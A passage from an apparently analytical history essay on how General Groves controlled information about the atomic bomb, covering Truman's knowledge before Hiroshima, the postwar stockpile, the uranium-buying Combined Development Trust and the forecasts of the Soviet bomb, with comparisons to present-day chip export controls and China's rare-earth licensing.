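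However, *Atomic Fission* (1945), the memo Groves prepared for Truman's first full briefing, supports part of the story. Groves wrote in it that Stimson and Marshall had taken reports to Roosevelt "from time to time". Officials delivered these in person and then returned them to Groves, so that all the papers stayed in one place. If they always did this, Roosevelt left no set of reports in the White House for Truman to read.

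Groves also wrote that Roosevelt had personally ordered extraordinary secrecy. Isenstein's statement that Groves kept the president "in the dark" therefore needs qualifying, since Roosevelt had asked for much of that secrecy himself.

Congress knew much less. According to Norris, Bush brought in the Army partly because a large sum is easier to hide in a growing military budget. The money came from two general Army accounts, one for engineering services and the other for speeding up production. By the end of March 1945, the project had spent $1.493 billion. With Roosevelt's approval, officials explained the project's purpose in general terms to four senators and to the Speaker, majority leader and minority leader of the House, so that the necessary appropriations could pass. When other members of Congress passed on questions from citizens, the War Department replied that military security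 prevented an answer. Groves noted that these members had been "most cooperative" in accepting this.

### The case for compartmentalization

The project did face espionage. Groves told Truman that Soviet diplomats and agents had been seeking information about it since early 1943. At least two project scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to Moscow from Los Alamos. Norris reports an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme 18 months to two years, partly because its scientists could avoid dead ends.

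At Los Alamos, Groves had accepted a looser version of his own rule. Most of the scientists there wanted to discuss everything with one another. In a policy memo for the laboratory, Oppenheimer tried to find a middle ground between that and what Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, calls Groves's "stifling compartmentalization". Soviet intelligence would have wanted people at Los Alamos under any rules, because the scientists designed the bomb there. The fact that the worst known leaks came from the site with the most open discussion therefore gives some support to Groves's stricter rule, but only limited support.

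Compartments also made the work manageable. Goldberg at first shared the common picture of Groves as a bumbling officer obsessed with procedure, but after working through the archives he concluded that Groves was "a genius at putting large organizations together", who could break an enormous job into pieces and reassemble the results. In *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), he argued that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components. On this view, compartmentalization was partly a way to run a project in which a physicist, a pump manufacturer and a construction crew did not need to understand each other's jobs.

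Norris's biography, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite, calls security through compartmentalization the "secret of Groves's power". But Norris also describes other sources of power. In the Nuclear Museum's *Meet General Groves*, he says Groves had the full support of the president and the secretary of war, and credits the timing of the bomb to Groves's drive and administrative ability. In his 2013 interview, Norris said that other officers in the Corps of Engineers could have done the job.

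The two historians' assessments make it hard to say how much of Groves's influence came from information alone. Marshall and Stimson trusted him, the AAA rating gave him materials, and he was good at the work. But compartmentalization left his superiors with few people who could tell them whether he was right.

### What Truman heard before Hiroshima

Truman became president on 12 April 1945, after less than three months as vice-president. *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?* (Cirincione), an essay drawing on Wellerstein's book, quotes a letter in which Truman told his daughter that Roosevelt never talked to him confidentially about the war. Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April.

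Stimson brought a three-page memo about the bomb's political meaning. He called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" and warned that the United States would almost certainly not remain its only owner indefinitely. Groves's 23-page memo covered the physics, the three enrichment methods, the plants, the agreements with Britain, the uranium purchases, foreign programmes and the budget.

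The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein. Even if nobody had spoken, that would have left less than two minutes for each of the 26 pages, most of them about subjects new to Truman. Groves recalled many years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson told him that they could not be more concise because the project was so big. Groves was relieved that Truman did not seem worried about the cost.

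Groves filled this memo with facts, if anything too many for the president to absorb at once. He also presented the use of the bomb as a plan already under way rather than as an open question. He wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" and that an air group was about to leave for its overseas base, but he did not name a city.

The memo gave a schedule for two bomb designs. The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, and the implosion bomb used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Groves expected the first gun-type bomb around 1 August and a second by the end of the year. He hoped to test the implosion design in July and to have one such bomb every ten days from late August. Anyone who remembered these dates would have expected about three weeks between the first attack and the second.

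The implosion test succeeded on 16 July, while Truman was in Potsdam, Germany, to meet Churchill and Stalin. Groves's first full report reached Stimson there on 21 July, and Stimson took it straight to the president. Groves estimated the explosion at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, or more. Stimson recorded that the news gave Truman "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram from George Harrison, Stimson's aide. Harrison wrote that the first bomb "of tested type" should be ready in the Pacific about 6 August and the second about 24 August, with perhaps three more in September and seven or more in December. Truman said this was just what he wanted, because he now knew when to issue the Allies' public warning to Japan.

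"Tested type" meant the plutonium bomb. Harrison did not mention in this passage that the untested uranium bomb would be ready at nearly the same time. A reader who missed what the phrase meant would have expected one bomb in early August and no other for two and a half weeks. Wellerstein thinks it is unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession, as they did on 6 and 9 August.

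Truman and Stimson also talked about Kyoto, Japan's former capital, which Groves wanted to bomb first and Stimson had fought to take off the target list. In his diary, Stimson described their conversation on 24 July as mainly about strategy. Destroying the city, he wrote, might make the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war. In his own journal the next day, Truman instead wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" rather than at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". On the same day, officials finalized the order for the attacks.

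### Did Truman know that Hiroshima was a city?

Hiroshima was a large city with a military base in it, and soldiers made up fewer than 10 percent of the casualties. The people who chose it knew they were targeting a city. In May 1945 the project's Target Committee had recommended that any small military target lie inside a much larger area the blast could damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

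Wellerstein argues that Truman did not understand until after the attack that Hiroshima was a city and not purely a military target. He thinks Stimson contrasted Kyoto, as a civilian city, with Hiroshima, as a military target, and that Truman took the contrast too literally. He also argues that Truman had no warning that a second bomb was about to be dropped.

Some of Wellerstein's best evidence comes from a radio address that Truman gave on 9 August. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog in 2018, Wellerstein compared the final text with five earlier drafts. Truman wrote the first draft and helped revise it. The second through fifth drafts described Hiroshima as "purely a military base", and the second explained that the Americans had not wanted to kill women and children. In the final address, Truman omitted "purely" and said only that the Americans had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as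 possible".

In between, on the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the damage to Hiroshima. The New York Herald Tribune reported the same day that the bomb had destroyed 60 percent of the city. If Wellerstein is right, the president learned what kind of place Hiroshima was at about the same time as newspaper readers.

According to Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of the 2025 book, Stimson's notes on his briefings never indicate that he told Truman civilians would die. Officials also gave Truman a sample announcement naming "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. In *Q&A*, Wellerstein told the historian Will Thomas (2026) that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final strike order. Stimson and Marshall approved it, and in Wellerstein's view they would not necessarily have thought Truman wanted or needed to see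 it.

Wellerstein acknowledges that most historians disagree. They generally assume that Truman must have seen the strike order, and they do not treat the journal entry as a sincere mistake. The older view that Truman gave the order also remains common. In *'Empire of Ashes' revisits the decision to use atomic bombs against Japan*, Davies (2026) introduced a July radio discussion by asking what had led Truman to order the weapon's use.

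Wellerstein's evidence is open to doubt. Truman's final address still called Hiroshima "a military base" after he had seen the photograph, so he gave at least one misleading description when he knew better. A sceptic could also read his journal as a record of what he wanted to believe or wanted others to believe. Wellerstein himself suggests that Truman, who did not usually keep a diary, may have kept this one as raw material for the address. If so, the journal is weaker evidence of what Truman believed than a private diary would normally be, and it is not independent of the address.

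The timing of the drafts does not fit perfectly either, because the fifth draft still says "purely" even though it includes language from a letter dated 8 August, the day Truman saw the photograph. The drafters may not have revised the word yet. Truman also had Groves's estimates of the explosive power, and he could have asked how a bomb of that size would spare the people living near a base.

Even so, Wellerstein's reading explains the change in Truman's language better than the alternatives do, though he called the 2018 argument "highly interpretive" and said it was not conclusive. He also accepts that some conversations left no record, but thinks historians have too readily filled the gaps with what would make sense in hindsight. He told Thomas that knowledge can include half-understandings and confusion, so the question of what Truman knew may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Eric Ross on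 Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* calls the book a major contribution.

Norris explains Truman's passivity differently. He thinks the momentum behind the bomb, with Groves driving it, was so great that Truman hardly had a decision to make. Truman would have needed a very strong reason to stop it while American soldiers were dying every day. If Norris is right, better information before 6 August might have changed nothing.

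The evidence also does not suggest that Groves tricked the president about Hiroshima. If Truman misunderstood, it was most likely because of a conversation with Stimson, who probably did not intend to mislead him. Secrecy made such a mistake harder to catch because few people knew enough to notice it.

### Presidential authority after Nagasaki

On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next plutonium core was ahead of schedule. It could leave for the Pacific within days, and the Army could use it on Japan within a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

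That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but according to Wellerstein, documents from the time show him doing everything he could to get the next bomb ready.

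Truman already had the power to require his approval for every bomb, as he had been commander-in-chief since April. On Wellerstein's account, he had not understood what the bombs did or how soon the next one would come. Once he did, he took back the decision over their use within a day or two.

The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Japan offered to surrender at about the same time, and a president who had understood everything from the start might also have paused then. It is also unclear exactly when Marshall wrote his note. Wallace's diary supports the view that civilian deaths weighed on Truman, but it cannot show that he would have stopped without the surrender offer.

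The rule outlasted the war. Cirincione traces the president's exclusive control of nuclear weapons to this moment, and notes that a president can now order their use without anyone else's agreement. In its summary of the book *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society presents Truman's misunderstanding, and how it weighed on him afterwards, as the main reason no country has used the bomb in war since.

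### Planning without knowing the stockpile

Truman now controlled the use of the bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that in 1946 neither he nor anyone else in the government had a clear idea of how many there were. The armed services were planning for a possible war with the Soviet Union without this information.

In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee chose 17 Soviet cities as targets. Its plan called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven. None of the bases in the plan had storage for the bombs or the pits needed to load them into aircraft.

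Zaidi and Dafoe describe the figure of 196 in one place as what the planners thought the Air Corps would need, and in another as what they assumed it had. The first description would not necessarily show ignorance, since planners can ask for weapons they know do not exist yet. But other evidence of ignorance does not depend on this plan. In 1946 Curtis LeMay, then in charge of the air staff's research and development, complained that secrecy about the number and nature of atomic bombs kept the Air Force from planning properly to deliver them. Some staff officers were not sure how the government would allow them to use the weapon. The Joint Chiefs complained in the same period that they could not get Groves's intelligence, and the services' war plans contradicted one another.

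The United States had a strong reason to keep the number secret, because an arsenal of seven bombs was much less frightening than the one people abroad could imagine, and the Soviet government would have been glad to know its size. But officials could have kept the figure from Moscow without keeping it from the officers who would have had to use the bombs, and certainly without keeping it from Truman, though he could presumably have learned it at any time by insisting on a count.

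Truman learned the size of the stockpile after the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in 1947, with Lilienthal as its first chairman. The new commission took an inventory and reported to the president on 3 April (the date given in Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*). Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him how few bombs the country had. He had been president for almost two years and had sent Baruch to the United Nations to negotiate over the weapon without a clear idea of how many the United States had.

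## Knowing the supply chain: uranium after 1944 and chips today

Groves had a survey of the world's uranium at a time when Truman had no count of his own bombs. Uranium had few industrial uses before the war, mainly as a yellow pigment, so mining companies had barely looked for it and most people thought it was rare. Groves set up a secret programme, code-named the Murray Hill Area Project, to find out where it was. Its staff went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves also sent geologists abroad. The bomb project created a company with Union Carbide to run the survey, as the Nuclear Museum explains elsewhere, so foreigners who met the geologists presumably took them for ordinary prospectors.

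### Buying the ore

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy what the survey found. Groves chaired the Trust, which had six members. The other Americans were the geologist Charles Leith and George Harrison, the aide who later cabled Stimson at Potsdam. Britain appointed the banker Sir Charles Hambro and a Treasury official, Frank Lee, and Canada appointed George Bateman, who had managed its wartime metals supply. The Trust answered to the Combined Policy Committee, through which the three governments managed their work on the bomb.

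Ordinary payments for the ore would have left records that congressmen could ask about. The project therefore moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, from which he paid for the survey and the Trust's purchases, according to the Nuclear Museum. Even a legislator who knew roughly what the bomb cost would have had trouble discovering that the government was buying foreign mines.

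The richest source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and the Trust persuaded the Belgian government to give it exclusive rights to the output. It also pursued thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into another material for bombs. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record Groves's report on the purchases in December 1945. African Metals, the company that sold the Congo ore, wanted a gold clause to protect its payment under two new contracts, but US law did not allow one. The British accepted the clause for their share, and the Americans paid a 15 percent premium on theirs instead.

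Groves was also trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium, which was enough for a country to do extensive experiments. In Travancore, a princely state in India, mining of thorium-bearing sands had stopped and the British had full control of exports. Brazil had agreed in July to an arrangement for similar sands. The policy was to mine the best ore as early as possible, and Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years.

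The minutes also show how little supervision the Trust received. Groves told the committee that its membership had changed considerably and asked it to restate the policy of seeking exclusive control of raw materials everywhere. Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as secretary of war, saw no alternative until there was some wider international arrangement. Byrnes, Bush and the British ambassador agreed. The minutes record no other discussion of the policy, which covered every uranium deposit in the world. Groves was both chairman of the Trust and the committee's American joint secretary, so he helped write the minutes of the body that supervised him, as he had done with the Military Policy Committee during the war. Byrnes, who chaired the meeting, told the secretaries to leave the two master copies of the committee's papers in the War Department.

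### What the 97 percent covered

The committee also had a letter from Groves to Patterson about the survey's results, dated 3 December 1945. The State Department later published it as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). Groves reported that the Trust's countries appeared to control 97 percent of uranium output. Later accounts often change this to 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which is less careful than the letter's division of the ore into three groups.

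| Uranium | Share in the Trust's area | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing it | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if nobody considers the cost | 35%, in the United States and India | Soviet Union and Argentina |

The first figure measures what mines were producing, so a country that had not yet opened its mines would barely affect it. It was therefore a good guide to what Moscow could buy abroad but a poor one to what it could mine at home. The third row put the Soviet Union among the countries with the largest low-grade deposits. Groves wrote that Soviet resources were far inferior and probably could not be used "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

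He also warned that the figures were rough, that the Trust could never control all of the world's uranium, and that geologists thought there might be more in unexplored parts of China and Portuguese West Africa. He assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. He ended the letter with an instruction to keep the information secret from Americans as well as foreigners, because some might be tempted to profit from it. That was a sensible worry for a buyer, since sellers raise their prices when they know that somebody wants every ton. The secrecy also meant that no American geologist or economist outside the programme could examine the condition about costs.

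### How the uranium supported the forecast

Groves sent the letter four days after he gave the senators his forecast of 15 to 20 years. In a 2010 review of Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* for American Scientist, the physicist Frank von Hippel reports Gordin's view that the long forecast rested largely on the uranium contracts. Presumably, the reasoning was that a country without rich ore would have to find poor ore, build mines and mills in remote places and learn to extract small amounts of uranium from large amounts of rock before it could run the reactors and enrichment plants that Groves thought were the hardest part.

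In public, he used only the second half of this argument. His testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy was about factories and management, and gave no hint that ore mattered much. He said that at least half of DuPont's 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford had needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. With help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery, he said a country could cut the time to five to seven years.

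When a senator did ask about raw materials, Groves declined to answer in public and told the reporters sitting behind him that declining to discuss something did not mean there was anything there, or even that he knew the answer. As in Dye's disclosure model, outsiders could not tell whether there was anything to disclose. Groves may simply have been following good security practice, since an officer who refuses only the sensitive questions reveals which ones they are, but the effect on his critics was the same either way.

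However, they could still attack the forecast. McMahon had no information about uranium, but he found the forecast's weak point. When Groves argued that no country was rich enough to ignore what such a project would do to its economy, McMahon replied that cost had never been a factor in making war. He recalled an American embassy official who had said before the war that Hitler could not afford to fight. Groves answered that factories, raw materials and labour set the limits, even if money did not. He also said that he knew of no country pursuing a bomb with anything like American vigour, and that the others were still talking and working in their laboratories. In fact, Stalin had made the bomb his highest national priority more than three months earlier, after Hiroshima.

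The most important question was whether the Soviet government would take the cost of uranium into account, and anyone could ask it without a security clearance. McMahon had no way of knowing that General Groves's survey depended on the same question. If he had read the letter, he could have asked Groves why he expected Stalin to care what a ton of uranium cost.

### The rival forecasts

Groves had given much shorter estimates earlier that autumn. Gordin collects these and other people's forecasts, and the table adds an earlier one by Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard.

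| Forecaster and date | Time needed | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3 to 4 years to reach the US position at that time | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 for a first test |
| Groves, September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| Groves, October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
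| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA, September 1948 | Not stated as a period | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Leo Szilard was a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort and whom Groves detested. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz was also a physicist. The date for Bush and Conant allows for the nine and a half months the United States still needed before its first test. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September, after American aircraft had picked up radioactive particles.

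The forecasts differ in what they measure. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and that they kept saying it as the years passed. He cites Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who wrote in December 1945 that Russia could "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years. Vandenberg may have been repeating Groves, whom he had questioned at the hearing two weeks earlier, rather than disagreeing with him. Groves had told the same committee that other nations could catch up on the basic science in about two years.

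Gordin also notices that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts, and that shorter forecasts were more accurate. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was at least four years away and might not come before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that year that the Soviet Union would not have one for a long time, and later admitted it was "a bad guess". Bush and Conant are an important exception. They were among the best-informed people in the government, and Bush sat on the committee that supervised the Trust, yet they gave the shortest forecast in the table. The forecasts seem to have differed more because of what each person thought of the Soviet Union than because of which secrets they knew.

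### Where the forecast went wrong

The Trust did make things harder for Moscow. Gordin writes that the uranium shortage was among the factors that most slowed the Soviet programme, along with damaged heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy. Groves had correctly identified the obstacles but misjudged how much a dictator would spend to overcome them. Stalin could send prospectors across Central Asia, strip factories from Eastern Europe and impose the sacrifices on a population that had no way to object.

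Most of the early Soviet ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union's own deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan looked promising but were so isolated that building the roads and other facilities needed to mine them took years. By 1948 Soviet-controlled mines were producing enough ore for an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum, and neither Groves nor any other Western official had a good idea of how much they produced.

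Soviet scientists also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, according to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, later said this had saved about a year in building the first production reactor. The amount found was roughly what Groves treated as the minimum for an atomic project, although it is unclear whether his figure was for metal or oxide.

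Von Hippel goes further and says that controlling uranium could never have stopped the bomb from spreading, because uranium is everywhere, even in seawater, from which countries could extract it. He is right about the long run. But in the few years that concerned Truman, it mattered a good deal whether a country had rich ore or had to process huge amounts of poor rock, so the Trust probably slowed the bomb's spread somewhat.

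Groves knew more than anyone else about Soviet attempts to penetrate the project, yet Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for espionage in his forecasts either. Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent who worked at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, passed on some of the Trust's secrets. The Soviet government therefore knew things about American uranium buying that the senators on McMahon's committee did not.

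### Who heard it

Groves had been using the uranium argument in private since at least the spring of 1945. On 28 May Szilard and two other scientists visited James Byrnes at his home in South Carolina. Byrnes was then Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, and became secretary of state in July. In recollections published after his death, Szilard recalled warning Byrnes that using the bomb might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. According to Szilard, Byrnes replied that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia.

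By his own account, Szilard answered that the Soviet Union would have access to some rich ore in Czechoslovakia and that such a vast country very likely had low-grade ore of its own. He had seen no survey and relied on general knowledge of geology, but he was right on both points. In this case, a critic heard the premise behind the forecast and immediately identified its main flaw.

The story comes only from Szilard, who told it long after the Soviet test had proved him right. Byrnes remembered the meeting mainly because he disliked Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy. Groves may have said there was no uranium in Russia, or he may have said something more careful that Byrnes simplified. When the Combined Policy Committee discussed Groves's letter in December, someone pointed out the Soviet low-grade deposits. According to the State Department minutes, the answer was that using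 them would require a revolution in extraction technique. Groves also said there was no evidence of any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. This was true, but Western governments had almost no way of getting such evidence.

Byrnes, Patterson and Bush therefore knew about the Soviet deposits by the end of 1945. Groves had given them both the facts and a judgment about what they meant. Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked a geologist or a Soviet specialist for a second opinion.

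The long forecast also reached people who disagreed with Groves about policy. In the Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants, whom he had not wanted appointed, wrote that the situation would have changed profoundly within "the next five to twenty years". Groves had given the House the same range in October, although the consultants presented it as covering honest differences of opinion. They also wanted the international authority to take control of raw materials before taking on most of its other work. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) describes Gordin's point that the consultants' plan assumed the United States could control the ore supply, even though Americans knew very little about Soviet deposits.

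Baruch heard Groves's views more directly. Groves served on Baruch's panel of technical advisers, and Baruch recruited Farrell, Groves's wartime deputy, to his staff. Baruch negotiated as if the United States had time to wait for acceptable terms, an approach that made sense if its monopoly would last a long time.

### Would a better estimate have changed policy?

Groves's forecast influenced these men only if they would have acted differently had he said five years. The case for its influence is weakest for Byrnes, who heard two estimates in May 1945. The Interim Committee discussed Bush and Conant's estimate, and Groves told its members that twenty years was more realistic. Byrnes wrote in his memoir *Speaking Frankly* (1947) that he had concluded another government would need at least seven to ten years, so he seems to have discounted Groves's figure by about half.

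Byrnes had other reasons for his policy. Szilard recalled him saying that the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Eastern Europe, and that Congress would want results for the $2 billion it had spent. A five-year monopoly would have been long enough for both purposes. His approach also changed while the forecast stayed the same. In the autumn of 1945 he hoped the bomb would give him leverage over the Soviet Union, but in December he went to Moscow and agreed to create the UN commission on atomic energy.

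In September 1945 Stimson gave Truman advice that allowed for uncertainty about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. He said Moscow might need as few as four years or as many as twenty, and that the date mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union was a willing partner by then. Excluding it, he warned, would probably start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", as American Scientist quotes him. Truman read this but did not offer the Soviet Union a partnership. Gordin thinks that Republicans in Congress would have "eaten the President alive" if he had proposed sharing atomic secrets, and a different forecast would not have removed that obstacle.

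Truman also kept his low opinion of Soviet engineering long after the evidence had changed. In January 1953, a few days after leaving office and more than three years after announcing the Soviet test himself, he told a reporter he was not convinced the Russians had a working atomic bomb. If he could doubt a test that his own scientists had confirmed, he would not have given much weight to a shorter forecast in 1945. Groves probably gave him a respectable reason for a view he already held.

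Truman chose Baruch because he needed someone conservative senators would trust, and those senators would have demanded strict terms in any case. A forecast that the American monopoly would end sooner might have made Baruch more willing to compromise while it lasted. But it might also have strengthened those who wanted to attack Soviet plants while only the United States had bombs. Officials discussed such a war in these years, though Truman never seriously pursued it. It is hard to say how much harm the longer forecast did without knowing which of these effects would have been stronger.

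Confidence in a long monopoly probably had a clearer effect on intelligence. According to Houghton, the government broke up the wartime organization that had correctly judged the German bomb programme and was slow to rebuild it, because scientific and intelligence leaders thought they had years or even decades. Analysts then had little information from the Soviet Union and based many of their estimates on the American and German programmes. Policymakers saw no urgency in those estimates, so nobody hurried to collect better information, which Houghton describes as a vicious cycle. The forecast weakened independent intelligence on Soviet mines and factories, the only thing that could have corrected it. Groves did not cause this alone, since Washington was cutting most of its intelligence services after the war and almost everyone expected the Soviet bomb later than it came.

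### What a buyer or seller can see

The Trust had the power both to deny others uranium and to learn about the supply chain. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains how these two powers go together. New participants in international networks tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so most of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can cut others off, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. It can also learn from what passes through, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

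Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed data from SWIFT to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Farrell and Newman add that a government with a hub also needs laws and agencies capable of using it, which is why some countries with important hubs get little out of them.

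The Trust shows a tension between the two effects. It could block sales to Moscow, and it learned about prices, reserves and governments' plans to nationalize their uranium by dealing with almost every seller. But it could see only the trade it took part in. Once shut out of the market, the Soviet Union got its ore from mines where no Western company was buying, selling or supplying equipment. As a result, Groves learned less about the Soviet Union than about any other country, although it was the one he was most determined to exclude.

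Advanced chips come from a similar network. A few firms, such as Nvidia, design the chips used for AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. TSMC depends on machines from suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The US government has legal power over much of this chain because almost every part of it uses American tools and software. The firms had the information about the chain, and US officials, unlike Groves, did not start with a survey of their own.

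This became obvious during the chip shortage of 2021, when carmakers were stopping production lines and nobody in the government could say exactly where the bottleneck was. In September the Commerce Department asked companies across the supply chain for their inventories, order backlogs, delivery times and largest customers for each product, with answers due by 8 November. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had other tools if companies did not respond. South Korean and Taiwanese firms worried about exposing their customers, and TSMC said it had answered without revealing data on individual customers.

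More than 150 organizations replied. In January 2022 the department reported that buyers' typical stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. This was useful information that no single company could have calculated. But the firms had chosen what to reveal, and the department could do little to check their answers. The request is an example of a weak form of the panopticon effect, in which the owner of the network has to ask its members what they see.

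### Following restricted chips

The US government needed more information after October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, then had to know where chips went after the first sale. Chips are small and valuable and can pass through several distributors, so a company in Singapore or Malaysia may be only the first of several buyers.

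Twice the important evidence came from people taking products apart. In September 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a new Huawei phone and found an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Raimondo told Congress later that month that the government had no evidence SMIC could make such chips in large numbers. Like Groves's statement about Soviet ore, hers described what the government knew, and listeners could easily mistake it for a description of what China could do.

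In October 2024 TechInsights, a private laboratory, found that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped shipments to a customer whose design appeared to match. TSMC had apparently not known who would end up with the chip, and the department learned that Huawei had it from TSMC and TechInsights. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that presumes many advanced chips are restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for them. The rule gave the department more sources of information, though most were still chip companies.

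Teardowns can show who made a chip, but not how many like it have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in the previous year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By December, US prosecutors had announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, since tighter rules would reduce its sales, but it also knows more about its distributors than almost anyone in government.

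The rules have since moved towards demanding information in exchange for access. In January 2026 the bureau said it would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Exporters would have to show that there was enough supply for American customers, that the buyer had adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Nvidia had also developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. Such software would give regulators information that sales records lack, but it would also give foreign buyers a reason to distrust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a tracking or shutdown function. Nvidia denied that it did.

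### What China asks for in return

China has a comparable position in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and factory equipment. It refines most of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, its commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. European car suppliers soon closed production lines because approvals were slow.

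Applicants had to explain who would use the material and for what. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that officials were also asking some foreign companies for details of their production processes and confidential customer lists. The ministry could learn from the answers which factories would stop first if it withheld a licence, and which Western weapons makers depended on a particular component. It could combine hundreds of applications from competing firms that would never have shown them to one another.

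A Chinese official could fairly reply that every export-control system, including the American one, asks about end users. A government cannot keep magnets out of missiles without asking what buyers plan to make. The same form can serve both purposes, and outsiders cannot tell which officials in Beijing read it. Companies can protect themselves a little by describing their products vaguely, but vague applications are more likely to be delayed.

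In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and required case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with potential military applications. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026. The April licensing system and its questions stayed in force. Some exporters later received general licences that let them supply named customers for a year, which reduced the paperwork for buyers the ministry already knew. Western governments responded by paying for mines and magnet plants outside China. Companies that switch to these suppliers no longer have to describe their customers to Beijing.

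## Deciding who is allowed to know

An official who issues security clearances decides who may learn certain facts, much as one who issues export licences decides who may buy a product. Control over clearances can also determine whose opinion counts. People with clearance read the secret papers and attend the meetings. Everyone else can still offer a view, but insiders can dismiss it as uninformed. If a critic persists, an official can question whether that person is loyal or discreet, then cite those doubts as grounds for refusing or withdrawing access. The critic then knows less and is easier to dismiss.

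Each of these steps can also be reasonable. Governments have real secrets to keep, uninformed opinions are often worse than informed ones, and a few people around the bomb project did spy for the Soviet Union. It is hard to tell whether officials excluded someone because of the risk they posed or because of what they were arguing.

### Bohr and Szilard

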